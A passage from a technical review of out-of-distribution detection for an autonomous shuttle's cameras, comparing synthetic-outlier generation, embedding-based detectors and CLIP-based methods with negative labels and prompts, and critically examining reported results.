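On the machine-labelled test, A ranks above B and appears to meet a 95% requirement that it fails. The test also counts B's 85 additional finds as false alarms. A larger test labelled the same way would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting these errors.

People can avoid this problem by labelling the test images without seeing the machine's boxes. If they only correct existing boxes, they may overlook an object that has none. Griffin and colleagues could report the weak result on driving images only because independent human labels existed. Davidson and colleagues likewise found by manual review that their language model sometimes reversed a relationship, pairing "bicycles in front of the car" with code for a car in front of bicycles. *SearchAD* shows that human labelling can work on a large scale, but people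 make mistakes too. Embacher and colleagues had every image reviewed at least twice and required more than 98% labelling accuracy, which they checked on a random tenth of each batch.

### Creating artificial outliers

A detector often improves if its training includes examples of what it should reject. Real examples are expensive, and some are dangerous to collect, so researchers generate them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *FodFoM*, combined four foundation models to make two kinds of fake outlier. The first kind resembles a known class without quite belonging to it:

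1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes each training image. Its captions are too general, with "bird" where the class is "brambling", so the researchers put the class name in front.
2. CLIP turns each caption into an embedding t. The captions of one class form a cluster with mean μ.
3. The method selects the captions furthest from the mean, 20% or 30% of each class depending on the dataset, and moves them slightly further out: t′ = t + γ(t − μ)/‖t − μ‖, where γ is the length of the step.
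4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that takes CLIP text embeddings as input, draws a picture from each t′.

The second kind is a background with the known object blurred. GroundingDINO, which locates objects from a text description, draws a box around the object, and a filter blurs everything inside it. The method skips images where the object fills at least half the picture. These fakes address a known weakness of classifiers, which often accept a strange object if it appears against a familiar background.

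Chen and colleagues then trained a classifier with one extra class for all the fakes. They also used a contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. To measure the effect of the fakes, they trained versions with and without them, keeping the contrastive loss in each. The table gives the FPR95, the share of outliers missed, averaged over several outlier sets.

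| Fake outliers in training | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ImageNet-100 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 40.5% |
| Blurred backgrounds | 51.2% | 34.8% |
| Generated images | 39.6% | 36.2% |
| Both | 33.2% | 33.4% |

The fake images helped, but on the larger photographs blurring alone gave most of the benefit, and captioning and image generation together added only 1.4 percentage points. The gain also varied with the network. Compared with ordinary training, the full method reduced missed outliers on CIFAR-100 by 30 points for an 18-layer network but by only 6 points for a 34-layer one.

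None of these experiments used driving images, and the blurring step may not transfer well to them. Blurring the bird in a photograph removes its main subject, but a street scene with one blurred cyclist is still a street scene, and a detector trained to reject it might learn to look for artificial blur. Inserting strange objects into a scene seems closer to what the shuttle needs. Hodge and colleagues mention Dream-Box, which generates OOD objects as visible images so that engineers can inspect them and learn how the detector fails.

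### The circularity of generated data

Hodge and colleagues point out that generating data is circular. Engineers do it to fill gaps they have found in their dataset, yet the generation is "bootstrapped using the existing dataset", so it can reinforce the biases and noise already there.

FodFoM starts each generated image from a caption of a training image and moves that caption in a direction that depends on the average of its class. If the shuttle's recordings contain no wet streets at night, no caption will mention them, and the fakes will probably lack them too. If the recordings contain mislabelled images, the method writes the wrong class name into the caption and generates fakes around it. FodFoM also doesn't check whether a generated picture has left its class, so some fakes may teach the detector to reject familiar things.

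Pretrained models bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. An engineer can ask an image generator for a sofa on a wet street even if the fleet never recorded one. But the engineer has to think of a hazard to request it, so hazards that nobody thinks of remain missing from the dataset.

Using one model for several jobs makes this worse. Suppose a team searches its archive with CLIP, generates outliers from CLIP embeddings and builds the detector on CLIP. An object that CLIP represents poorly is then likely to be missing from the search results, the artificial outliers and the test set. The detector is also likely to miss that object on the road, even though all the team's test results could look good.

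Detectors trained on generated outliers can be tested on real outliers that played no part in training or generation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many standard outlier sets contain some images of the known classes, and they also tested their detector on NINCO, a cleaned set of real images. It missed 58.0% of the outliers there, compared with an average of 33.4% on the standard sets. The best of the five rival methods in that comparison missed 61.8%. VOS, an earlier method that creates artificial outliers as embeddings instead of pictures, missed 86.9%.

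The NINCO test compares complete methods, though, so it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the synthetic data. The comparison with and without synthetic data used only the standard sets. For a convincing test, the shuttle team would train two detectors that differ only in the synthetic data, set both to the same low false-alarm rate, and compare their misses on real objects in real streets. Those objects should come from sources that don't depend on the foundation model, such as remote operators' reports and staged encounters. The team also needs to check whether the model's pretraining data included the same images.

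## Building a detector from image embeddings

The simplest detector built on a foundation model needs only a set of ordinary reference images, with no examples of hazards. It raises an alarm when a new image's embedding lies too far from those of the reference images. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first systematic test of this design on driving scenes.

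### The procedure

1. Choose an encoder F and freeze it, so that its weights stay as they were after pretraining. It turns an image x into an embedding f = F(x), typically 500 to 1,500 numbers long.
2. Embed the reference images.
3. Fit a model of where those embeddings lie.
4. Score each new image by how well its embedding fits that model. Here a high score c(x) means familiar.
5. Set a threshold t and raise an alarm whenever c(x) < t.

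The reference images determine what the detector treats as familiar. Keser and colleagues used the perception network's training images, so "OOD" in most of their results means unlike the Cityscapes training set. If a team adds foggy images to the reference set, the detector will tend to accept fog, even if the perception network performs badly in it.

This detector is a wrapper because it uses nothing from inside the perception network. A carmaker can therefore add it to a network bought from a supplier who keeps the internals secret.

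The threshold should come from ordinary images not used in step 3, because a model usually fits the data it was trained on better than new data. A threshold that accepts 95% of such images is easy to find, but the shuttle's limit on unnecessary stops was much stricter, at about one false alarm in 2,900 checks. Setting a threshold that strict would take tens of thousands of held-out images from many separate drives. The Cityscapes validation set, which supplied the ordinary images in most of these tests, has only 500.

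### From cosine similarity to normalizing flows

The quickest score is the *cosine similarity* between the new embedding f and the mean reference embedding f̄:

c(x) = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Keser and colleagues also tried averaging the new image's similarity to every reference image, which they consider too slow for live use. A team can speed this up by scaling each reference embedding to length 1 and computing the mean of the scaled embeddings in advance. The average similarity is then the dot product of that mean with f/‖f‖, where f is the new image's embedding.

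Cosine similarity ignores how widely the reference embeddings spread in each direction. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the reference embeddings were normally distributed around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in the first number and 0.1 in the second. The point (0, 0.5) is nearer the mean than (1, 0) but much more unusual. It is five standard deviations from the mean along the second direction, and fewer than one in a million reference images lie that far out. About a third lie at least as far out as (1, 0) along the first direction.

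*Mahalanobis distance* takes the spread into account. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the formula for embeddings of text, and it works the same way for images. The team computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the reference embeddings, then scores a new one by

d²(f) = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

In the example, d² is 1² / 1² = 1 for the first point and 0.5² / 0.1² = 25 for the second. Cosine similarity to the mean is undefined for both points, because a mean of (0, 0) has no direction. If the whole cloud shifts so that its mean is (0, 10), the strange point becomes (0, 10.5) and has a cosine similarity of 1, while the ordinary point becomes (1, 10) and has a similarity of 0.995. Cosine similarity therefore ranks the ordinary point as the stranger of the two.

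If the second number tracked contrast, which varies little on clear days, this weighting would make even light haze stand out. But the weights depend only on how much the reference images varied, not on danger, so a new road colour could get as high an anomaly score as a sofa.

A single mean also works badly when the reference images form separate groups. Suppose day images cluster around −5 on some scale and night images around 5, in equal numbers and each with a standard deviation of 1. Their overall mean is 0, so Mahalanobis distance treats an image at 0 as perfectly typical, although hardly any reference image is near it. A *Gaussian mixture* fits several bell-shaped clusters instead:

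p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πₖ is the share of images in cluster k, N is the normal density, and the score is log p(f). In the day and night example, the density at 0 is about 130,000 times lower than at either cluster's centre. With one cluster, the mixture ranks images exactly as Mahalanobis distance does.

Fitting the mixture takes a lot of data, because each cluster's covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries for an embedding of 768 numbers. Cityscapes has only about 3,000 training images. Keser and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, which favors a high likelihood L and few parameters k.

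Clusters in real embeddings may also be curved. A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that learns a reversible map g, which bends and stretches the reference embeddings until they look like a standard normal cloud. The density of a new embedding is then

p(f) = N(g(f) | 0, I) · |det J(f)|

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives, and its determinant corrects for the stretching. Keser and colleagues built g from layers that split their input into halves x₁ and x₂, keep x₁ as it is, and change x₂ to x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁). Small networks learn s and t. Because x₁ passes through unchanged, each layer is easy to reverse, and the logarithm of its determinant is just the sum of the values in s(x₁).

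Suppose the two-number embeddings lie around the curve x₂ = x₁², with a standard deviation of 0.1 in x₂. A single layer with exp(s) = 10 and t = −10x₁² turns x₂ into 10(x₂ − x₁²), which straightens the curve and raises the standard deviation to 1. The point (1, 1) is on the curve and maps to (1, 0), so its second coordinate is at the mean. The point (1, 0) maps to (1, −10), which puts its second coordinate ten standard deviations below the mean.

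### Unfamiliar objects

Keser and colleagues compared 19 encoders from four families. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. DINO learned from unlabeled ImageNet photographs, and DINOv2 from a much larger unlabeled collection. Grounding DINO, despite its name, is an object detector that finds whatever a text describes, and its training data included boxes that people drew around objects. The study used only the image encoders of CLIP and Grounding DINO.

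One test of semantic shift used Lost and Found, a set of German street photographs with real obstacles such as traffic cones and lost cargo. The other used Cityscapes scenes to which an image generator had added strange objects. The table gives the FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted, on Lost and Found for the strongest encoders of each family.

| Encoder | Cosine similarity to mean | Gaussian mixture | Normalizing flow |
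|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50x64) | 27% | 23% | 37% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 59% | 45% | 59% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 37% | 39% | 46% |

The names in brackets are network designs. Grounding DINO improved greatly with a flow, while the other three did worse with a flow than with a mixture. On the painted objects, Grounding DINO's missed detections fell from 82% with cosine similarity to 2% with a flow. The embedding must have contained the relevant information, but comparing it with the mean did not reveal it.

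That 16% is probably optimistic. It is the lowest of 95 combinations of encoder and scoring method, and nobody chose the combination before seeing the test results. But luck can't fully explain the result, because the smaller Grounding DINO network also reached 16%.

A score for the whole image also doesn't show what made it unusual. Lost and Found comes from different recordings than Cityscapes, so a detector might respond to the street or the camera instead of the cone. The painted objects avoid this problem because the streets are the same, but the image generator may have left traces that real objects wouldn't. Doing well on both tests is better evidence than doing well on either alone. A stronger test for the shuttle would use photos of the same streets with and without the object, taken by the shuttle's own cameras.

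Small objects are hard to detect with any whole-image embedding. For a camera with a 50-degree field of view and images 2,048 pixels wide, a 20 cm object 30 m away is about 15 pixels tall. If the encoder's software first shrinks the image to 224 pixels across, the object is less than two pixels tall. Finer detail seems to help. DINO splits an image into square patches, and when it was used with a Gaussian mixture, reducing the patch width from 16 pixels to 8 cut missed detections on Lost and Found from 55% to 45%.

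Keser and colleagues also measured the speed of the 19 encoders on a data-centre graphics card. The slowest, the Swin-B version of Grounding DINO, processed 16 full-size images a second, while CLIP's ResNet-50 processed 64.

### Weather and light

For covariate shift, the researchers used existing datasets that add artificial fog, lens flare or raindrops to Cityscapes images. They also used real photographs from ACDC, which pairs each scene in bad conditions with the same place in clear weather. For the ACDC tests, they used ACDC's clear-weather images as the reference instead of Cityscapes. These are the FPR95 results with a normalizing flow.

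| Condition | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (ResNet-50x64) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| Artificial raindrops | 0% | 4% | 0% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 35% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
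| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |

Grounding DINO detected the artificial raindrops perfectly but missed 35% of the real rain images from ACDC. The artificial drops sit on the lens and distort the picture, while the real images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. A team that tested only with artificial rain would have greatly overestimated its detector.

Accepting images of wet roads and light fog may be correct for a shuttle that has to run in those conditions. But the detector gives only one score per image, so a team can't set the threshold to accept haze without also accepting some objects whose scores are no more unusual than those for haze.

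DINOv2 did badly in almost every condition, even though in the BRAVO competition a network built on it detected unfamiliar objects much better than one built on an ImageNet model. That network was further trained on street scenes and scored individual pixels, so its success doesn't carry over to a frozen embedding of the whole image.

### Why fog can disappear from an embedding

A likely explanation is the way DINO and DINOv2 learn. During training, the network receives several versions of one photograph with different crops, colours and amounts of blur, and learns to give them matching outputs. This is useful for recognition, but if an encoder gave a foggy street and a clear one the same embedding, every score computed from that embedding would also be the same, whether it came from a flow or a mixture.

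Real encoders only partly remove such differences. With a Gaussian mixture, the smallest DINOv2 model missed 16% of the artificial rain images and 23% of the real fog images, while the largest missed 61% and 63%. Larger models may have learned to ignore weather more thoroughly. At night, however, the smallest model missed 63% and the largest 31%. DINO also detected heavy fog far better than DINOv2, although it learned in a similar way, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

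CLIP's embeddings change with an image's appearance. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-based detectors that had to accept familiar objects even in altered images. Their AUROC was more than 20% lower on artificially corrupted photographs than on the originals. This sensitivity to appearance was a fault in that test, but it is useful in a detector that has to notice fog.

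An engineer can use separate detectors for the two abilities. A monitor of simple image properties, like the one in the runway study, takes little compute and responds directly to fog, so it could run beside an embedding detector chosen to detect objects. Each would have its own threshold, but unnecessary stops caused by either would count toward the shuttle's limit.

### The comparison with ImageNet-trained encoders

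To find out how much the broad pretraining contributed, Keser and colleagues repeated the procedure with networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. These are the FPR95 results on four test sets.

| Network and scoring method | Pretraining | Lost and Found | Painted objects | Heavy artificial fog | Artificial raindrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, flow | Grounding DINO | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
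| Swin-B, flow | ImageNet | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| ResNet-50, mixture | CLIP | 36% | 66% | 47% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, mixture | ImageNet | 62% | 75% | 28% | 23% |

Broader pretraining improved detection of unfamiliar objects in both pairs. For fog and rain, it helped Swin-B but made ResNet-50 clearly worse, possibly because CLIP learned from captions, which usually name the objects in a picture and seldom mention thin fog. However, the same CLIP network missed only 7% of the real fog images in ACDC, so its weakness may be specific to artificial fog.

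The study also gives two different values for the fog result of the CLIP ResNet-50 with a flow. The comparison with ImageNet lists 53%, while the full results list 23%, slightly better than the ImageNet network's 25%. The 53% looks like a copying error, because it matches the value in the full results for a different scoring method. Only the mixture results support the conclusion that CLIP did worse on fog.

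The Swin-B comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of broader training data. Grounding DINO was trained to locate objects, many of them small, while the ImageNet network was trained to name the main subject of a photograph. The researchers also combined features from Grounding DINO's last three layers, which may preserve more detail than the last layer alone. Grounding DINO's advantage could come from its training data, its training task or the combined layers. Model size and broad training data weren't sufficient for better detection, because DINOv2 ViT-L/14 missed 54% of the Lost and Found images with a flow, while a similarly large ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet missed 42%.

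Older filters mostly did worse. Keser and colleagues applied seven of them to a street-scene network, and several performed close to chance on Lost and Found. The exception was GradNorm, which examines the network's gradients, the values used to adjust its weights during training. It missed 43% of Lost and Found, 6% of the heavy fog images and none of the artificial rain images, but 94% of the painted objects. If a team is worried only about weather and has access to the network's internals, a filter like this could match a foundation model.

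### Whether strange images are the ones the network gets wrong

The researchers also tested whether their detector finds errors. They trained segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, on Cityscapes and ran them on street scenes from India. They ranked the Indian images with Grounding DINO and a flow, kept the most familiar ones, and scored the predictions on those by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the total area that either covers, then averages over the classes.

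| Images kept | mIoU, ResNet-50 | mIoU, ResNet-101 | mIoU, MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

Every network's results improved at every step, so the detector's score carries information about segmentation errors, even though the detector never used the segmentation networks. The gain is modest given how many images were discarded. Removing three quarters of them raised the ResNet-50's mIoU by 5.8 points, which still left it below 50, and its mean accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 62.8% to 65.2%.

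A vehicle still has to act when an image is discarded. The shuttle would have to brake or hand over control for three out of every four images, and drive on the remaining quarter with a network that still makes many mistakes. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a perfectly reliable fallback, because it drops discarded images from the average without penalty.

The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, would be stricter still. The same detector had an FPR95 of 0% on the Indian scenes, so this threshold would reject essentially all of them. A shuttle moved from Germany to India would therefore hardly drive at all. That may be the right response until someone has tested it there, but rejecting nearly every scene does not help in choosing which Indian streets are safe.

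### Predicting which people an object detector will miss

Another way to use an encoder is to train it on the perception network's actual mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch did this for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). They labelled an image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it and "safe" otherwise.

Their monitor combines YOLOv8's internal features with a DINO embedding of the same image. Two small networks turn these into 64-dimensional embeddings, e₁ and e₂, and the safety score is their cosine similarity. Training raises the score on safe images and lowers it on unsafe ones, while YOLOv8 and DINO stay frozen. The two embeddings should then diverge when an image is unlike the data either model was trained on. The monitor accepts an image only if its score is above 0.843. By comparison, two random directions in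 64 dimensions have a cosine similarity near 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.125.

The researchers set that threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of safe validation images. On 2,693 everyday photographs containing people, YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. With monitors that measured only how unfamiliar its features were, YOLOv8 found about 65%, hardly better than with no monitor.

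Most of that advantage comes from the labels. A more conventional classifier, trained on the same labels and both sets of features, reached 83.7%. Replacing DINO with DINOv2, CLIP or a similar encoder changed the result by less than one percentage point. The choice of encoder mattered far more in Keser and colleagues' tests, where the detector had no labelled mistakes to learn from.

The 84.5% is also a poor guide to availability. The 5% covers only safe images, and the monitor rejects unsafe ones too. YOLOv8 missed more than a third of the people, so unsafe images may make up a large part of the test set. A vehicle would need a fallback for every image the monitor rejects.

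The gains were smaller on unfamiliar kinds of images. The paper's conclusion claims 85% recall both on familiar data and on "novel visual domains", but its own results show an average of 34.2% across six such domains, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. In bad weather, the most relevant domain for a vehicle, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. In cartoons that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 still missed about four in five people, so the two embeddings evidently did not always diverge on images the models handled poorly. On sketches and handmade figures, simple novelty monitors did better than the trained one.

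This matches the runway study, in which the error monitor lost most of its power under heavy noise. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor may also have learned from somewhat unrepresentative mistakes, because it was trained on the same images as YOLOv8. A shuttle team could avoid this by collecting the network's errors on recordings that were not used to train the network.

### Newer encoders

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to frozen embeddings from DINO, DINOv2 and three sizes of DINOv2's successor, DINOv3. The driving results don't fully support the title's general claim about scaling, since the largest DINOv2 was often worse than the smallest at detecting weather.

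*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) instead trains a small classifier on frozen embeddings from the largest of its four DINOv3 models and treats low confidence as the sign of an OOD image. One of its tests is to separate small photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers, which is a far-OOD problem. A street with one unfamiliar object is much closer to the reference images. Before choosing DINOv3 for the shuttle, a team would need to repeat the Lost and Found and ACDC tests with it, at the image resolution and false-alarm rate the vehicle will use.

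## Building a detector from language: class names, prompts and multimodal chat models

A detector built from image embeddings uses reference photographs to learn what is familiar. A vision-language model can use a list of class names instead, so a team can add electric scooters to its shuttle's known classes just by adding a phrase. Language can also describe hazards that no list of objects captures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

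### Matching an image with class names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to move each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The embedding of a cyclist photograph is therefore closer to that of "a photo of a cyclist" than to that of "a photo of a lorry". To classify an image, CLIP computes the cosine similarity sᵢ between the image's embedding and that of the phrase for each class i, then picks the class with the highest sᵢ.

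This always produces a class, even for a sofa. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned the similarities into a familiarity score called maximum concept matching (MCM):

S(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The detector raises an alarm when S falls below a threshold. The temperature τ controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences between similarities. These invented examples use three class names.

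| Image | Similarities | S at τ = 0.01 | S at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cyclist | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.9999 | 0.356 |
| Unknown object | 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.336 |
| Known van that also resembles a lorry | 0.30, 0.29, 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.345 |
| Unknown object, slightly like one class | 0.21, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.340 |

A threshold can separate the scores only if they are in the right order, and at τ = 0.01 the bottom two rows are in the wrong order. The low temperature makes the score depend mainly on how much better the best name fits than the second-best, which penalises the van for fitting two names. In the top two rows, the low temperature widens the gap between the scores from 0.02 to 0.42, but a threshold can separate 0.36 from 0.34 just as well.

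At τ = 1, the score is approximately (1 + s_max − s̄)/K, where s_max is the highest similarity, s̄ is the average and K is the number of names. The score depends on the gap between the highest similarity and the average, so the van ranks as more familiar than either unknown object. Ming and colleagues used τ = 1 and found that τ = 10 worked about as well, as expected, because a higher temperature mostly rescales the same gap.

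With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k as the known classes and four other image collections as OOD data, MCM had an AUROC of 90.8% and an FPR95 of 42.7%. Using the highest similarity without MCM's formula raised FPR95 to 69.1%, probably because some images match almost any text fairly well. A Mahalanobis detector on embeddings from the same image encoder had an AUROC of only 73.1%.

Long lists of names seem to make detection harder. Average FPR95 was 0.3% with ten known ImageNet classes, but 32.6% with 100. Each extra name is one more that an out-of-distribution image could wrongly match. The shuttle's list would be short, which helps.

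However, most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, while a street scene has many. A picture of a sofa in the road also contains the road, a kerb and several cars, so the whole image would probably match a known class name well. The shuttle would have to apply MCM to crops of individual objects instead. If the cropping step only finds objects from known classes, it won't pass the sofa to CLIP.

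### Supplying names for the unknown

If engineers can guess which unfamiliar objects will appear, they can add those names to the comparison. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried this with two collections of small photographs, using CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the unknown one. The classes are similar enough to make this a near-OOD test. With only the 100 known names, CLIP had an AUROC of 69.5%. They then added the ten unknown names, converted all 110 similarities into probabilities and used the total probability of the known names as the familiarity score, which raised the AUROC to 94.7%.

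An AUROC of 94.7% doesn't mean that the detector caught 94.7% of the unknown images. The figure is also easy to confuse with the 88.25% AUROC on ImageNet-1k that *OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists in a comparison table row labelled "Fort et al." That row's figures also appear in Ming and colleagues' table, for a fine-tuned image classifier that uses no outlier names.

Fort and colleagues also tested themselves on the two collections and estimated human performance at about 96%. A different model, fine-tuned on the known classes and given one example image of each unknown class, reached 98.7%. One example image of an unknown class may therefore help detection more than the class's name, but the comparison is uncertain because the models differ.

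Both methods depend on knowing which classes will turn up. Ming and colleagues object that such a list is typically unavailable. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that "unknown" in this literature often means only that the images are unseen, while the text is known. A shuttle team does have a partial list, from its hazard analysis and remote operators' reports. Adding "sofa" and "mattress" to the comparison is easy and probably worthwhile, but it gives no assurance about objects that nobody listed.

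### Thousands of negative labels

Another option is to compare the image with a large part of the dictionary. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, took nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Their method, NegLabel, compares each word's text embedding with those of the known class names and keeps the 10,000 words that are least similar. To stop one unusual class name from excluding a useful word, it uses the 95th percentile of a word's similarities instead of the highest. The familiarity score is the known names' share of the total:

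S(x) = Σ_known exp(sᵢ/τ) / (Σ_known exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σ_negative exp(sⱼ/τ))

Suppose τ is 0.01 and 100 negative words each have a similarity of 0.20 to every image. The cyclist from the earlier example then scores 0.995 and the first unknown object scores 0.045. If that object is a sofa and one of the negative words is "sofa", with a similarity of 0.30 to the image, the object's score falls to 0.0002.

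So the method can reject an object whose name isn't on the list if the object matches the known names no better than it matches unrelated words. This is a weaker assumption than Fort and colleagues', but it fails for objects that resemble a known class. A mobility scooter might match "motorcycle" at 0.27, which would give it a score of 0.92. NegLabel tends to discard the words that could correct this, such as "mobility scooter" itself, because they are too close to a known name. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism. The mistake could matter on the road, because a planner will predict much faster movement for a motorcycle than for a mobility scooter.

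A long list also creates accidental matches with familiar images. NegLabel limits the damage by dividing the words into groups and averaging the groups' scores, so that one bad word affects only its own group. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, examined the false alarms that remained in CSP, a successor to NegLabel, and found three causes:

- A photograph of a daisy matched the known name "daisy" at 0.319 but the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy" at 0.348, because CLIP tends to prefer specific names.
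- A photograph of a beach matched "beach" at 0.275 and "costa rica" at 0.315, although it wasn't taken there.
- A photograph of a bee on a flower matched "bee" at 0.302 and "tickseed sunflower" at 0.319.

To fix the daisy and beach problems, NegRefine uses a language model to filter out negative labels that are proper nouns or subcategories of a known class. This removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about a quarter of the list. For the bee, it tests the two names joined as one phrase. "Bee and tickseed sunflower" matched at 0.344, clearly better than the flower's name alone, so NegRefine raises the familiarity score.

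That last rule could be dangerous on a street. If a crop shows a sofa in front of a parked car, "car and sofa" will probably match it better than "sofa" does. The rule would make the crop look more familiar because of the car, even though the shuttle would hit the sofa. Ansari and colleagues assume that no known label is relevant to an OOD image, which is reasonable for photographs of single subjects but not for traffic.

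More recent methods choose the words differently. *NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to object detection, which is closer to the shuttle's task. A language model proposes candidate labels, and the method keeps those least similar to the known class names, so it may also discard the names of near-OOD objects. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such selection rules don't capture how words relate in meaning. It corrects for the resulting bias and claims state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks.

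### Learned negative prompts

CLIP's text encoder first converts each word of a prompt into a vector, and training can adjust these vectors directly, so a prompt doesn't have to consist of real words. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this to learn prompts that mean roughly "not a bicycle" or "not a car". Their method, NegPrompt, needs 16 images of each known class and no OOD images.

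It starts by learning a positive prompt for each class, which replaces "a photo of a" with trained vectors. It then freezes the positive prompts and learns several negative prompts per class, with three training objectives:

1. Each known image should match all the negative prompts equally. A negative prompt for "bicycle" that still described bicycles would match them better than the other negative prompts do, so this objective pushes it away from them.
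2. Negative prompts should stay close to the positive prompt for their class. Otherwise they could drift to a region that no image ever matches.
3. The negative prompts for one class should differ from one another, so that they cover different ways of not belonging to it.

The detector then computes the MCM score with the negative prompts included in the denominator. An OOD image should match a negative prompt, which lowers the highest probability among the known classes.

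NegPrompt assumes that unknown objects lie just outside the known classes in CLIP's embedding space, in directions that the negative prompts happen to cover. It targets the near-OOD objects that NegLabel's word selection neglects, and the NegPrompt paper reports a consistent lead on hard ImageNet tests. But training uses no OOD images, so nothing confirms that a prompt trained to mean "not a bicycle" will match a real mobility scooter.

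Its prompts also transfer to new classes. Because the learned vectors are separate from the class name, a team can train them on some classes and insert the names of others later. Li, Pang and colleagues tested this by training on 10% of the classes. A shuttle team could add "electric scooter" this way without collecting training images, though it would still need test images.

### Results on cleaner test sets

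NegLabel's main result on ImageNet-1k was an AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 25.4%. OT-DETECTOR did slightly better, with 94.5% and 23.7%. Both used the same four OOD collections as Ming and colleagues, and three of those contain many images that belong to ImageNet classes. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check that found such images made up 59.5% of the sample from Places and 25.6% of the sample from Textures. Their own check of SUN found 26.2%. A detector that correctly accepts these images gets a worse score, so small differences on these sets are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

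Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the methods on four collections with much less overlap. The table gives each method's FPR95 on ImageNet-1k with the same CLIP model.

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | NINCO | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (2022) | 32.2% | 41.0% | 79.3% | 52.6% |
| NegLabel (2024) | 1.9% | 28.6% | 68.7% | 35.1% |
| CSP (2024) | 1.5% | 28.9% | 68.7% | 34.5% |
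| NegRefine (2025) | 1.5% | 23.9% | 62.0% | 30.1% |

Negative labels worked almost perfectly on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, probably because WordNet contains many names of plants and animals. NINCO is harder, and even the best method accepted more than 60% of its unknown images. In another test, Ansari and colleagues treated 99 ImageNet classes as known and ten others as unknown, and NegRefine accepted 41.0% of the unknown images.

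*OT-DETECTOR* has a further problem for a vehicle, because it scores a whole set of test images together. It treats detection as a transport problem in which n images each send out a mass of 1/n and K class names each receive 1/K. A familiar image can send most of its mass to one closely matching name, so one part of each image's score is the largest mass it sends to any name.

When the method scores a single image, that image must send exactly 1/K of the mass to each class name. The largest mass is therefore always 1/K, and the rest of the score reduces to the image's average similarity to all the names. The shuttle could score a batch of recent images instead, but the method would still require every class to receive the same mass, even though a minute of driving contains hundreds of cars and perhaps no cyclists.

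None of these tests used driving images, and FPR95 allows 5% false alarms, about 150 times the shuttle's limit. The tests do show that negative labels clearly improve on MCM, and that the choice of unknown images can matter more than the choice of method.

### Familiar objects in misleading combinations

All the detectors above look for objects that fit no known name. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) studied scenes in which every object is familiar and only the combination is misleading. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a billboard with a stop sign in its picture in some runs and a truck carrying a traffic light in others. The car's planner obeyed every stop sign and traffic light that was detected, so correctly recognizing the sign on the billboard would make the car stop in the road beside it.

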